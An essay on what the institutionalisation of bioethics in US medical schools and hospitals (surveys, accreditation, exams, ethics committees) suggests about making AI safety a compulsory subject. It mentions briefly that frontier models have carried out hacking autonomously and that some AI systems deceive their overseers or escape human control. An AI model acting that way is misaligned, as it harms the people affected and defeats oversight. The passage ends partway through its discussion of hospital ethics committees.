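# What the spread of bioethics teaching suggests about making AI safety a standard subject

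## Why compare AI safety teaching with bioethics?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as when doctors may switch off a ventilator, who should receive a scarce organ, and what researchers owe the people they experiment on. It took shape in the United States from the late 1960s, largely through the work of philosophers, theologians, lawyers and physicians. Medical ethics is an older term for the rules and moral judgement of doctors, and still a common name for what medical students learn.

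AI safety is a much younger field than bioethics. It covers research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from misuse, accidents, or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Bioethics is an obvious place to look for what might follow if universities made AI safety compulsory, because US medical schools have already made a similar change. In the early 1970s they treated ethics as an optional extra. By the mid-1980s most required it, and licensing examinations and accreditation (the periodic approval that a school or hospital needs from an outside body) later made the requirement hard to drop.

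### How bioethics began

Until the 1960s, doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes their approach as pragmatic: be competent, be professional, and do what is best for the patient. The American Medical Association had issued a code of ethics in 1847, but from 1903 until the 1970s it left physicians to interpret its principles for themselves.

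Medicine then began to raise questions that good bedside judgement did not settle. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist in Seattle, devised a shunt that made regular dialysis possible. There were too few machines, so a committee chose which patients would be treated, and in 1962 *Life* magazine told the country how the committee chose. Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in 1967. A year later a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a definition of brain death, which made it easier to obtain organs for transplant.

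In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 unethical or questionable studies on human subjects. In one, researchers infected children with hepatitis at a New York institution for the mentally disabled.

The Hastings Center's *Bioethics Timeline* lists these events. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Center in 1969 as the first formal institution anywhere for the study of ethical problems in medicine and biology. Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971, and both had foundation funding. Around the same time, medical schools started to appoint philosophers and theologians to teach medical ethics, which caused some surprise.

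In 1932 the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama, and it went on withholding treatment long after antibiotics could cure the disease. Irwin Schatz, a Detroit physician, wrote to the Service in 1965 to question the study's morality, but the Service ignored his letter. When one of its own investigators objected, it convened a review committee and then decided to continue until every participant had died, so that it could perform the autopsies. The investigator leaked the story, Jean Heller of the Associated Press published it in July 1972, and public outrage shut the study down.

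The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute already existed when the story broke, so the scandal did not create bioethics, but it did lead to an official demand for bioethicists. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, the first national public body to shape bioethics policy in the United States. Two of its eleven members had trained in theological ethics, and it soon hired a philosopher as a consultant and asked many more scholars for essays. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) calls the commission the most important stimulus to academic bioethics, because it drew in people who would otherwise have stayed in more speculative work.

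### Three footholds and two outcomes

Over the next three decades bioethics became established in American medicine in three ways. Medical schools added it to the curriculum and examining boards tested it. Hospitals set up ethics committees, which are standing groups that advise on hard cases, draft policy and teach staff. Universities, hospitals and government bodies began to pay people to do bioethics for a living. Institutionalization is the general word for this shift from depending on enthusiasts to depending on requirements, examinations, budgets and permanent posts. A rough check is whether the course would still run if the person who started it left.

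Supporters of required teaching usually hope to change norms. A norm is a shared expectation in a profession about what its members should do, and colleagues enforce it by approving or disapproving. A hospital may have a rule that surgeons explain the risks of an operation, but the norm exists once other surgeons think badly of a colleague who explains them poorly. A similar norm in AI might be that nobody ships a model while a worrying test result is still unexplained.

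Required teaching may also change field composition, meaning the disciplines, training, employers, funders and outlook of the people who work in a field. Norms and composition concern different people. The Institute of Medicine separates academic bioethicists, who study the subject as scholars, from the physicians, nurses and scientists who learn some ethics as an adjunct to their main work. A compulsory course affects the physicians directly, but it changes the composition of bioethics only indirectly, through the teaching jobs it creates and the few students it persuades to switch fields. Similarly, an AI safety course could enlarge the pool of safety specialists without changing the average engineer's habits, or change those habits without enlarging the pool.

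### What AI safety covers, and why its teaching is now an issue

The boundaries of AI safety are less settled than the short definition suggests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of human control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and human autonomy). The first edition, a year earlier, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second left these out to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement the work of a United Nations panel.

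The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to narrowing of this kind when it determines what counts as AI safety. They want the field to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so a study of a biased hiring algorithm would belong as fully as a study of a system that deceives its overseers. They note that many researchers would accept this if asked, yet in practice treat the field as mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, supports the broader definition. It found a large body of concrete work on current systems, and it warns that tying safety to existential risk may drive away people who care about safety but doubt existential risk.

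How AI safety is defined matters to anyone designing a course. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge each other's work and whom the public regards as an expert. A required syllabus would fix those boundaries for a generation of students. Bioethics also had competing definitions. The biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter used the word in 1970 for an ethics of human, animal and natural life together, while scholars at Georgetown used it for something much closer to medical ethics. The Georgetown meaning became the usual one.

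AI safety teaching has become a topical issue in 2026 because of growing student interest and incidents in which advanced AI models carried out hacking autonomously. Geller (2026), in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, reports a surge of student interest in AI safety and new programmes across the United States, from undergraduate classes to professional certificates. Much of this teaching is in AI security, which prepares people to safeguard the systems that businesses and governments run and is only part of AI safety.

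The other reason is that universities are now designing AI degrees and deciding what their graduates must know. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) shows 73 majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations or specializations. It is probably easier to include a requirement in a new degree than to add one to an established degree, as medical schools had to do with ethics.

### Earlier comparisons

Muehlhauser made the comparison because Open Philanthropy was funding work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how young fields grow. He chose cases partly for their likeness to the AI risk field as he and his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and partly for the quality of the available histories. He covered bioethics most thoroughly. He concluded that the obvious methods of building a field (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres) often work, and that the early funders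 of bioethics also "got lucky" in how far their efforts reached. He acknowledges that his evidence is weak, since he read or skimmed only a few of the major histories, and that his summary might be substantially wrong. His question also differs from the one about compulsory teaching, because a field can grow, win chairs and journals, and advise governments without changing what ordinary practitioners do.

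Matthew Gaudet, who teaches in the engineering school at Santa Clara University, draws a more hopeful comparison in AI and Faith's *What Can Bioethics Teach AI Ethics?*, an essay he calls speculative. He sees four similarities between AI ethics, a field that overlaps with AI safety, and the medical ethics of the 1960s: rapid technical progress that raised new moral questions, scholars arriving from many disciplines, little exchange between those disciplines, and an industry without the habit of ethical reflection. Unlike in medicine, however, scandals over personal data, self-driving cars and biased algorithms did not lead to any equivalent of the National Commission, and he wonders why.

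Ethics committees spread through hospitals more slowly than Gaudet's essay suggests, though. Gaudet writes that hospitals throughout the country set up ethics boards during the 1970s and that the whole transformation took "one short decade". But a national survey published in 1983, which Muehlhauser cites through the historian Robert Baker, found ethics committees in fewer than one in twenty of the larger hospitals it covered, and the big increase came afterwards. If committees took until the mid-1980s to spread, the scholarly field was well over a decade old before it had much of a presence in hospitals. The history of bioethics is therefore a poor reason to expect AI safety to move from seminars to workplaces within ten years.

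The best-known sceptic of the comparison is the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks the conditions that support medicine's principles. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe patients a legal duty of loyalty. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish misconduct. Mittelstadt discusses published principles, but his argument also applies to courses. If medical ethics depends on these conditions to be effective, a lecture course copied without them might do very little.

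One of his four gaps has since narrowed slightly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. They also report that a few jurisdictions are making such practices legally required, although most remain voluntary.

Europe offers another reason for caution. In 1991 the European Commission appointed a small group of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology, when many citizens distrusted genetically modified crops and the Commission wanted the biotechnology industry to grow. The European Parliament later complained that the group paid too much attention to research interests and too little to effects on society. Institutions can adopt ethics to make their plans more acceptable, and a university or an AI company could use a compulsory AI safety course in the same way.

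### What a single case can show

People already use comparisons with older technologies to argue for particular ways of governing AI. A report by the research institute RAND starts from this observation and examines how nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering each resemble AI and differ from it. The comparison with bioethics should be examined in the same way, and it has some further weaknesses as evidence.

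Bioethics is famous because it succeeded. Muehlhauser also looked, more briefly, at two fields that grew slowly: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates in both fields courted the public before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, and the resulting hostility plausibly held them back. Early institutions can also close, which a study of bioethics alone would miss. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, the year the Tuskegee study became public, to advise it on new technologies, and closed it in 1995.

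We also can't observe what would have happened if American medical schools had never required ethics. Europe is the closest comparison. Baker observes that dialysis, transplants and other new technologies unsettled European medicine just as much, but that medical societies there kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists stayed in a secondary role. This contrast is evidence against the idea that new technology alone produced American bioethics, but it doesn't show whether ethics courses made American doctors behave better.

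The history of bioethics shows the order in which events happened and how some led to others. Research centres came before the scandal, for example, and the national commission came after it. The history also reveals links that nobody would have predicted. When medical schools began to require ethics, the medical profession had produced no textbooks of its own, so instructors used the one that two bioethicists had written, and students learned to think in its terms. This doesn't prove that the same will happen with AI safety, but it is a reason to ask who is writing AI safety syllabuses now.

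Judging any claimed effect of bioethics teaching requires knowing what changed, when it changed, and what else was changing at the time. Informed consent, the idea that patients must understand and agree to what doctors do to them, is an example. A California court used the phrase in 1957, a federal appeals court reshaped malpractice law around it in 1972, and American hospitals had a Patient's Bill of Rights in 1973. Required ethics courses spread in the following decade. If doctors told their patients more in 1985 than in 1965, the courses may have helped, but they came late, and fear of lawsuits had already given doctors a reason to tell patients more.

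The effect of AI safety courses in 2026 is similarly hard to isolate. Courses are multiplying while advanced models are in the news for hacking, companies write safety frameworks and some governments legislate. If AI researchers become more cautious in the next few years, even those who took a safety course may have changed because of these other developments.

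## How did ethics become a required and examined subject in medical schools?

For most of the history of medicine, students learned ethics by watching and imitating senior doctors. In *Bioethics Education*, Arnold and Forrow (1995) call this the apprenticeship model. In the early 1970s, medical schools, led by Pennsylvania State University, began to hire philosophers and theologians, who taught ethics in lectures and seminars instead.

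Some of the people behind this teaching wanted medical students to study the humanities more broadly, not only ethics. Medical educators worried that students were growing cynical and that the curriculum had become too technical. Their meetings with humanists led to the Society for Health and Human Values, incorporated in 1969. *A (Un)Natural Alliance* (2020), Horton's dissertation, follows the Society's main project, the Institute on Human Values in Medicine, from 1971 until it closed in 1981, when its funding from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, ended. Horton credits the Institute with some of the groundwork for ethics in the accredited curriculum, but the wider humanities never became a standard part of it. In 2000, 46 of the 125 US schools had a separate required course in medical ethics, and only 8 had one in medical humanities.

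Horton argues that medical schools have a scientific and corporate culture, and that new subjects gain a place more easily when their advocates present them in its terms. AI safety may start with an advantage, since much of it is technical work that a computer science department already recognises as the kind of work it does.

### What the surveys counted

Researchers have surveyed ethics teaching many times since 1972, but almost no two surveys counted the same thing. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Open Philanthropy, describes the 1972 survey, which 94 of 102 American medical schools answered. None of the 94 required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen said they taught none, 56 said they touched on it in related subjects such as legal medicine or psychiatry, and about a third offered an elective. Two years later, 97 of 107 schools reported teaching medical ethics, but only six required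 it. This was a small increase, since 79 of the 94 schools in 1972 had taught at least a little.

Coutts (1991), *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I*, is a literature review that covers the 1980s. Later researchers contacted the schools directly. Silverberg (2000), in *Survey of medical ethics in US medical schools*, wrote to 118 conventional schools and 16 osteopathic ones, which train doctors in a parallel tradition. DuBois and Burkemper (2002), in *Ethics education in U.S. Medical schools*, asked every four-year school for the syllabi of its required ethics teaching. Jarvis, Meltzer and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics Education in U.S. Allopathic Medical Schools*, emailed deans and ethics course directors in early 2022.

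| Year | Schools covered | What the survey counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 94 of 102 asked | A course that every student must take | 0 | Open Philanthropy, quoting Baker |
| 1974 | 107 | Any teaching of medical ethics | 97 | Arnold and Forrow |
| | | Any required exposure to it | 6 | |
| 1982 | 127 | Courses that included medical ethics | 126 | Coutts |
| | | Medical ethics as a required course | 38 | |
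| 1985 | US schools | Some form of "human values" teaching in the first two years | 84% | Arnold and Forrow |
| 1989 | 127 | A separate required course | 43 | Coutts |
| | | Ethics inside another required course | 100 | |
| 2000 | 125 | A separate required course | 46 | Arnold and Forrow |
| | | Ethics inside another required course | 104 | |
| 2000 (published) | 88 of 134 asked | A separate, structured programme | 69 | Silverberg |
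| | | No programme | 7 | |
| 2002 (published) | 87 of 121 asked | A required formal ethics course | 69 (79%) | DuBois and Burkemper |
| 2008 (published) | 59 usable replies from 125 asked | Any required coursework in bioethics | 59 | Open Philanthropy, quoting Baker |
| 2022 | 61 of 157 asked | A mandatory introductory course before clinical training | 54 (89%) | Jarvis and colleagues |

The share of schools requiring every student to take a separate ethics course, the strictest measure in the table, rose only from 30% in 1982 to 37% in 2000. The larger increase came earlier, from six schools in 1974 to 38 in 1982, when the national accreditation standards did not yet mention medical ethics. Most other schools taught ethics within another required course, as 100 did in 1989 and 104 in 2000. Some schools did both, so the figures add up to more than the number of schools.

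Loose definitions have misled later writers, most clearly about an 84% figure from the mid-1980s. Baker writes that 84% of medical schools in 1984 had a compulsory ethics course in the first two years. Arnold and Forrow give the same percentage, also for the first two years, but they date the study to 1985 and describe the teaching as some form of human values curriculum. Both probably refer to the same survey. The report Arnold and Forrow cite, by Janet Bickel for the Association of American Medical Colleges, supports their reading because its title refers to human values teaching programmes.

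The later numbers support it too. If 84% of schools (about 107) had required a separate ethics course in 1984, more than half of them would have had to drop it by 1989, when only 43 schools had one. Baker's version could still be roughly right if a few hours of ethics inside another course count as a course, because 79% of schools taught it that way in 1989. So most American medical schools did require some ethics teaching by the mid-1980s, as people say, but most did not require a separate course.

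The word "formal" is also ambiguous. DuBois and Burkemper found that 69 of the 87 schools that replied had a required formal course, but a count of all 125 schools at about the same time found only 46 with a separate one. Some of the 69 must have counted ethics taught as part of a larger course. In *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools' Curricula*, Pierson adds that schools use "integrated" both for a course that draws on several disciplines and for ethics spread across other courses. Pierson also names Johns Hopkins, in 1977, as the first medical school to put ethics in its curriculum, but the 1974 survey shows that this is wrong.

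The 89% for 2022 is likely an overestimate, because schools that take ethics seriously are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The firm finding is that 54 schools, about a third of those that Jarvis and colleagues approached, had a mandatory introductory course.

Nursing schools followed the same path. Coutts reports that 7% of bachelor's nursing programmes required ethics courses in 1977, and that a decade later 85% of responding schools taught nursing ethics. Here too, the true rise was smaller than it looks, because the second figure includes ethics taught within other required courses.

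### The national levers

By the early 1980s ethics teaching had spread much further than agreement on what to teach. *Basic Curricular Goals in Medical Ethics* (Culver, Clouser and colleagues, 1985), usually called the DeCamp Report, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that January. In it, ten physicians and ethicists reporting from the DeCamp Conference warned that a dean surveying the field might conclude that it had produced nothing fit to be a national standard. They argued that every US medical school should require basic instruction in ethics, and they proposed a minimum curriculum.

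The minimum had seven items. Students should be able to recognise the moral side of medical practice, obtain a valid consent or refusal, and decide when a doctor may withhold information or break a confidence. They should know how to proceed when a patient refuses treatment, and when a patient is partly or wholly unable to make the decision. They should understand the moral aspects of caring for patients with a poor prognosis.

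The group left out abortion, access to health care and doctors' obligations to society because there was no consensus on them. The remaining topics mostly concerned dealings between one doctor and one patient. British and Australian teachers later drew up broader consensus lists that included the distribution of resources, though Arnold and Forrow note that nobody knows whether this affected what students were taught. A committee drafting a common AI safety syllabus would face the same pressure to leave out disputed topics, because people in that field disagree so much about its scope.

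Accreditation had more force. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits the programmes that lead to the MD degree in the United States. In 1985, the year of the DeCamp Report, it introduced standards under which schools must include ethical, behavioural and socioeconomic subjects in the curriculum, and should present material on medical ethics and human values. The second provision later became a requirement too. The LCME's current element, *7.7 Medical Ethics*, requires schools to teach the subject both before and during students' work with patients, and requires students to behave ethically towards patients, their families and others involved in care. Schools have to explain where they teach and assess ethical principles, and how they identify and correct breaches. The element sets no minimum hours and prescribes no topics.

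In 1985 the accreditation standard mostly confirmed what schools were already doing, since in 1982 all but one had included ethics somewhere in their teaching. But it probably made the subject hard to remove. A dean who needed to save time could drop an elective whose founder had retired, but not a topic that accreditors would ask about at their next visit.

Even so, schools can go a long time without properly meeting an accreditation standard. Also in 1985, the LCME began to require each school to define its educational objectives and make them known to staff and students. When the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) checked in the early 1990s, it found that few schools had developed a coherent and comprehensive set. It reported this in *Learning Objectives for Medical Student Education* (1998), where it also offered its own set.

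One of the 1998 objectives is that students should know the theories and principles that govern ethical decisions, as well as the major dilemmas in medicine, particularly those involving the beginning and end of life or genetics. Under others, students should show compassion and honesty and be committed to putting patients' interests above their own. The AAMC meant the objectives as guidance and repeated that each school's faculty, working with the dean, decides the curriculum.

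Baker probably gives the objectives too much credit. He calls them a goal for all accredited schools and presents the 2008 finding that all 59 surveyed schools required bioethics as compliance with them. The survey's researchers described it as compliance with the LCME's requirements. Their account is more plausible, because a school can ignore an association's advice with few consequences, while ignoring its accreditor puts the whole programme at risk.

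The LCME is revising its rules on curriculum content. *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2027), its draft of the standards that will apply from July 2028, places human values in an element on professionalism and requires schools to teach the appropriate use of artificial intelligence in diagnosis and patient management. The AI requirement is part of one sentence, but every MD programme in the United States will have to satisfy it, which shows how quickly an accreditor can make a topic compulsory across a country once it decides to.

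Arnold and Forrow consider residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school, a critical period for ethics because it is when doctors first make decisions for which they are responsible. But ethics teaching came late to residency. In 1984, residents in 40% of internal medicine programmes had no formal exposure to clinical ethics. The American Board of Internal Medicine and the American Board of Pediatrics, which certify specialists, published reports in the 1980s that strongly encouraged programmes to teach ethics, and other boards followed.

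By the early 2000s the residency requirements in medicine, surgery, pediatrics and obstetrics-gynecology all included ethics education. In 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, the LCME's counterpart for residencies, described the competencies required of residents in every specialty, which included demonstrating a commitment to ethical principles on withholding care, confidentiality, informed consent and business practices. The Council later had each specialty define milestones, which describe the behaviour expected at successive stages of training, and supervisors rate residents against them.

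Enthusiasts therefore came first, followed by many courses, then an agreed minimum, and only then rules. Accreditors in the 1980s could require ethics teaching because nearly every school already had someone who could provide some.

### Ethics in examinations

Ethics entered the examinations through the same bodies. The internal medicine board reported in 1983 on how to evaluate humanistic qualities in its candidates, and the pediatrics board reported in 1987 on teaching and evaluating ethical decision making. By the early 2000s, the national boards, which American doctors take to qualify for a licence, included ethics questions, as did many of the specialty boards. Arnold and Forrow think the questions showed students that the subject mattered. They are more guarded about the questions' effect on ethics departments, whose position in most schools had improved only "a bit" and remained "tenuous".

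The schools' own assessment was more lenient. Most formal ethics courses graded students pass or fail, based on class participation, papers and essay exams. Twenty years later, the schools that replied to a survey by Jarvis and colleagues relied mainly on knowledge tests, attendance and participation.

A written question can test some parts of ethics well. Suppose a multiple-choice question is about an alert adult who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion, and candidates must choose what the doctor should do next. A candidate who picks the right answer knows that a competent patient may refuse and that the doctor should first check that she understands the consequences. The answer can't show whether the candidate would notice the problem if nobody had pointed it out, explain the risks clearly at the end of a long shift, or speak up as a junior doctor when a senior colleague was ignoring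 the refusal.

Arnold and Forrow argue that examiners can measure knowledge of ethical concepts and skill in reasoning, as philosophy teachers have always done, but that measuring behaviour or character is much harder. The AAMC conceded in 1998 that outcomes involving attitudes and values are difficult to measure. Some schools have tried the objective structured clinical examination, in which examiners score students as they deal with actors playing patients. This comes closer to measuring behaviour, but reliable scores require many raters, and few schools have used the examination to decide who passes.

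Examinations seem to affect what schools teach. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence on tests that doctors must pass before they can practise. It cites a survey of US medical educators, conducted after the national licensing examination added a part on clinical skills, in which more than a third reported changes to the objectives, content or emphasis of their curriculum. The new part tested how candidates dealt with patients, and a few written ethics questions would presumably have had a smaller effect.

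There is little evidence on whether examination results predict how doctors later behave. Archer and colleagues found 73 relevant papers, but only 24 contained evidence about the validity of the tests. Of these, a 2007 Canadian study found that doctors' scores on a national clinical skills examination correlated with later rates of complaints to medical regulators. A 2014 study found that the licensing scores of international graduates practising in the United States correlated with their patients' outcomes, but neither study was about ethics questions.

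Archer and colleagues also warn against reading these results as proof that the examinations work. Better doctors score higher, but no country has shown that introducing an examination improved its doctors. High scorers also tend to get jobs in better hospitals, which may account for some of the better outcomes. Nearly everyone who takes the US examination eventually passes.

Judgements of conduct during training are more directly linked to later trouble. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* compared supervisors' ratings of 9,340 doctors' professionalism and communication in the last year of residency with patients' complaints in the first year of practice. Fewer than one in ten doctors received the lowest ratings. These doctors' odds of being in the group with the most complaints were 1.20 times those of other doctors. The difference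 is real but small. If 10% of the others fell into that group, about 12% of the low-rated doctors would.

*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* draws on a related finding that students disciplined in medical school are more likely to be disciplined later by the state boards that license doctors. Both findings concern behaviour that supervisors and schools saw in trainees, and neither shows that an ethics course or examination would have changed it.

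### Britain and Germany

British medical schools came to require ethics by a different route, through a single regulator. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors and oversees their training, set up a committee on ethics teaching in 1984. The committee's 1987 Pond Report recommended that schools encourage the teaching of medical ethics but set no specific guidelines, and Arnold and Forrow report little progress at first. In 1993 the GMC's *Tomorrow's Doctors*, which set out what it expected from medical schools, mentioned ethics by name. Schools had to show that they met the GMC's terms, so they fitted some ethics into a crowded syllabus. In 1998 teachers of medical ethics and law agreed on a model core curriculum for schools.

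*Ethics and the GMC core curriculum* reports a survey of the 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom, 18 of which completed the questionnaire. By 1997, most of those 18 had a written syllabus, two-thirds examined the subject, and resources had improved considerably since the Pond Report. Most of the teachers, however, were still part-time or voluntary, and many schools said they urgently needed full-time ones. Unlike the United States, Britain also had no national licensing examination that could push schools to teach ethics. As late as 2016, Archer and colleagues described a system that depended on visiting examiners and GMC inspections, while a national test was still being planned.

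Since the winter semester of 2003/04, Germany's regulations for licensing doctors have required every medical student to study a combined subject called history, theory and ethics of medicine. *History, Theory and Ethics of Medicine* (Schildmann, Bruns and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of the 38 institutes responsible for the subject, 29 of which replied. Every student now had some teaching, but the amount ranged from one to six hours a week for a semester, with an average of a little over two. Ethics took up about half of the time. German teaching hours last 45 minutes, so if a semester has fourteen weeks, the average student received perhaps eleven or twelve hours of ethics.

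Staffing varied just as widely. Institutes had an average of 2.8 permanent teaching posts, but some had none and one had nine. Multiple-choice papers were the most common examination, and none of the faculties used observed clinical examinations for this subject. The difficulty institutes mentioned most often was too few posts, followed by too few hours and then the low regard in which other faculty members and students held the subject.

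Schildmann and colleagues found about as much variety among the courses as a 2006 survey had, so a decade of legal obligation had done little to make them alike. They report that some German teachers see the variety as a strength in an otherwise highly standardised degree, while others want a common minimum, partly because it would help institutes argue for more hours and staff.

Germany is a useful test of what a legal requirement can do by itself, because its rule came into force everywhere at once. The rule ensured that every faculty taught the subject, but the number of teachers and hours still depended on each faculty's willingness to pay for them, much as in the United States.

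### What held teaching back

American schools had the same shortages. In the early 2000s researchers asked medical school deans and ethics course directors what stood in the way of more ethics teaching. The most common answer was lack of time in the curriculum, given by 41% of deans and 57% of course directors. About a third of each group named a shortage of qualified teachers. Course directors cited lack of time in teachers' schedules more often than deans did (43% against 28%), and were about twice as likely to mention the cost of qualified teachers. Fewer respondents, between 11% and 16% of each group, blamed open resistance from students or other faculty members.

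Medical schools were short of teaching time before ethics courses began. Horton describes how, in the twentieth century, growing scientific knowledge filled the curriculum and pushed out humanistic subjects, partly because the profession valued research more. Adding ethics meant taking hours from other subjects, and anatomy and biochemistry teachers had long-established departments to defend their share.

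Teachers were scarce because few people had trained in medical ethics. Through the 1970s and early 1980s physicians and philosophers argued over which of them should teach it, but Arnold and Forrow judge that the shortage of trained people limited growth more than this dispute. Many programmes relied on staff who were interested in ethics but had little background in it. Universities responded with short courses and master's degrees, and the shortage has eased but not ended. Of the 210 people teaching required bioethics in the 2008 survey, fewer than half had published anything on the subject since 1990. In 2022, only 60% of responding schools trained their staff to teach ethics.

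Both problems are partly financial. Ethics teaching works best in small groups, which need many teachers. A physician who teaches gives up hours that could have brought in patient fees, and a philosopher or lawyer on a medical faculty brings in no clinical income. Arnold and Forrow note that funding for ethics programmes fell just as the subject became an accepted part of medical schools. Foundations and federal agencies had paid to establish it, and once schools had to teach it, they had to cover more of the cost themselves.

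### How much schools still differ

Requirements have made American medical schools more alike in whether they teach ethics than in how much of it they teach. Silverberg found that schools devoted between 5 and 200 hours to ethics over four years, with a median of 28. In 2008 the range was 9 to 125 hours and the median was 27.5. The 2008 survey suggested that ethics might be gaining time, because its average of 35.6 hours was higher than an earlier survey's 25. The two medians suggest that the typical school had barely changed and that a few schools with many hours were raising the average. An average of 35.6 hours is still only about 1% of the teaching in a medical degree.

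Most of those hours also came early, before students had patients. In 2008 schools taught an average of 15.9 hours of bioethics in the first year and 2.0 in the fourth. Students did not reliably get more ethics teaching in clinical departments. In the survey of deans and course directors from the early 2000s, 45% of respondents reported no ethics teaching in surgery, and 21% reported none in internal medicine.

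The content varies even more than the hours. The 58 syllabi that DuBois and Burkemper collected contained 1,191 different readings, only eight of which were listed by more than six schools. The average school covered 13 of the 39 content areas they identified. Teaching also varied in Canada a decade earlier. In 1991, fifteen of its sixteen medical schools taught and examined ethics in some form, but the required hours ranged from 10.5 to 45.

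Some of the gaps in ethics teaching concern problems that get doctors disciplined. Silverberg noted that state boards were disciplining a growing number of American doctors, most often over quality of care, sexual misconduct, alcohol or drug abuse, improper prescribing and insurance fraud. When he sorted the topics that schools said they taught, death and dying came up 19 times and doctors impaired by illness or addiction came up once.

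## Why does nearly every US hospital have an ethics committee, and do the committees change care?

Ethics committees reached American hospitals a little later than ethics courses reached medical schools, but they spread faster. About 1% of hospitals had one in the early 1980s, over 60% by the late 1980s and over 90% by the late 1990s, according to three separate surveys cited in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016). A change in norms should be easier to see in the work of committees than in the effects of courses, because committees deal with practising doctors and real decisions, while courses mostly reach students before they have patients.

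### What a committee does

Most ethics committee members work on cases, policy and staff teaching alongside another job. *Today's Ethics Committees Face Varied Issues* (Lappetito and Thompson, 1993) reports a survey of 600 Catholic hospitals, of which 329 replied. The average committee had 15 members. Almost all included doctors, nurses, administrators and pastoral carers, while 58% included an ethicist and 30% a patient advocate.

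Ethics consultation is advice on a particular case. Suppose a man is on a ventilator after a severe stroke. His doctors think further treatment is pointless, his daughter wants it to continue, and a nurse asks for a consultation. The consultant may be one person, a small team or the whole committee. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps that American guidance recommends. The consultant gathers the facts, clarifies the concepts and moral questions, identifies the morally acceptable options, and helps the people involved agree on one.

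Doctors and families can reject a committee's advice. In the Catholic survey, 6% of the committees had the power to make decisions, and nearly all the rest could only advise or recommend.

The committees' policy work covers matters such as when staff may withhold resuscitation. *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021) summarises a national survey of hospital ethics programmes led by Marion Danis of the National Institutes of Health. The survey found that programme staff reviewed existing policies more often than they helped develop new ones. In 77% of programmes they were also responsible for continuing ethics education for all hospital staff, so the committees are the main way ethics teaching continues after medical school and residency.

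### Seattle and New Jersey

Histories of ethics committees usually begin with the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the early 1960s. Its members were a surgeon and several lay people, including a minister, a housewife, a banker and a labour leader. They considered each candidate's age, sex, marital status, income, education and "future potential", and critics accused them of judging people's social worth. Unlike a modern ethics committee, it decided who received treatment. Aulisio counts it as a forerunner because Belding Scribner, who set it up, recognised that medical knowledge could not determine who should be treated.

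The idea of a standing committee in every hospital came more from a court case. In April 1975 friends found Karen Quinlan, a 21-year-old from New Jersey, unresponsive after a drug overdose. Doctors put her on a respirator, but she remained in a vegetative state. Months later her parents accepted that she would not recover and asked the hospital to remove the respirator. The doctors refused because they regarded removal as euthanasia, as did the American Medical Association at the time.

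In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the family's request under the constitutional right to privacy. It also said that Quinlan's guardian, family and doctor were to consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee" or a similar body. If that body agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", her doctors could withdraw the respirator without civil or criminal liability for anyone involved. Aulisio thinks the judges acted partly because they feared similar cases would overwhelm the courts.

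The court's name for the committee was misleading, because the court had assigned it a medical question about prognosis. According to the Institute of Medicine, New Jersey then issued guidelines for prognosis committees of physicians from several specialties. In 1977 the Hastings Center held a conference on what such committees should do. Most participants agreed that a committee drawn from several disciplines could be a valuable adviser to doctors and families.

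### What the first national survey found

The President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, a national advisory body, paid for the first survey of how common ethics committees were. For *Hospital Ethics Committees* (1983), Youngner, Jackson and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 602 hospitals. They counted only committees that could take part in decisions about particular patients before anyone made a final choice about life support.

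The survey found committees in 17 of the 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds (4.3%) and in none of the 202 smaller ones. Weighting the sample to match the country gave an estimate that about 1% of all hospitals had a committee.

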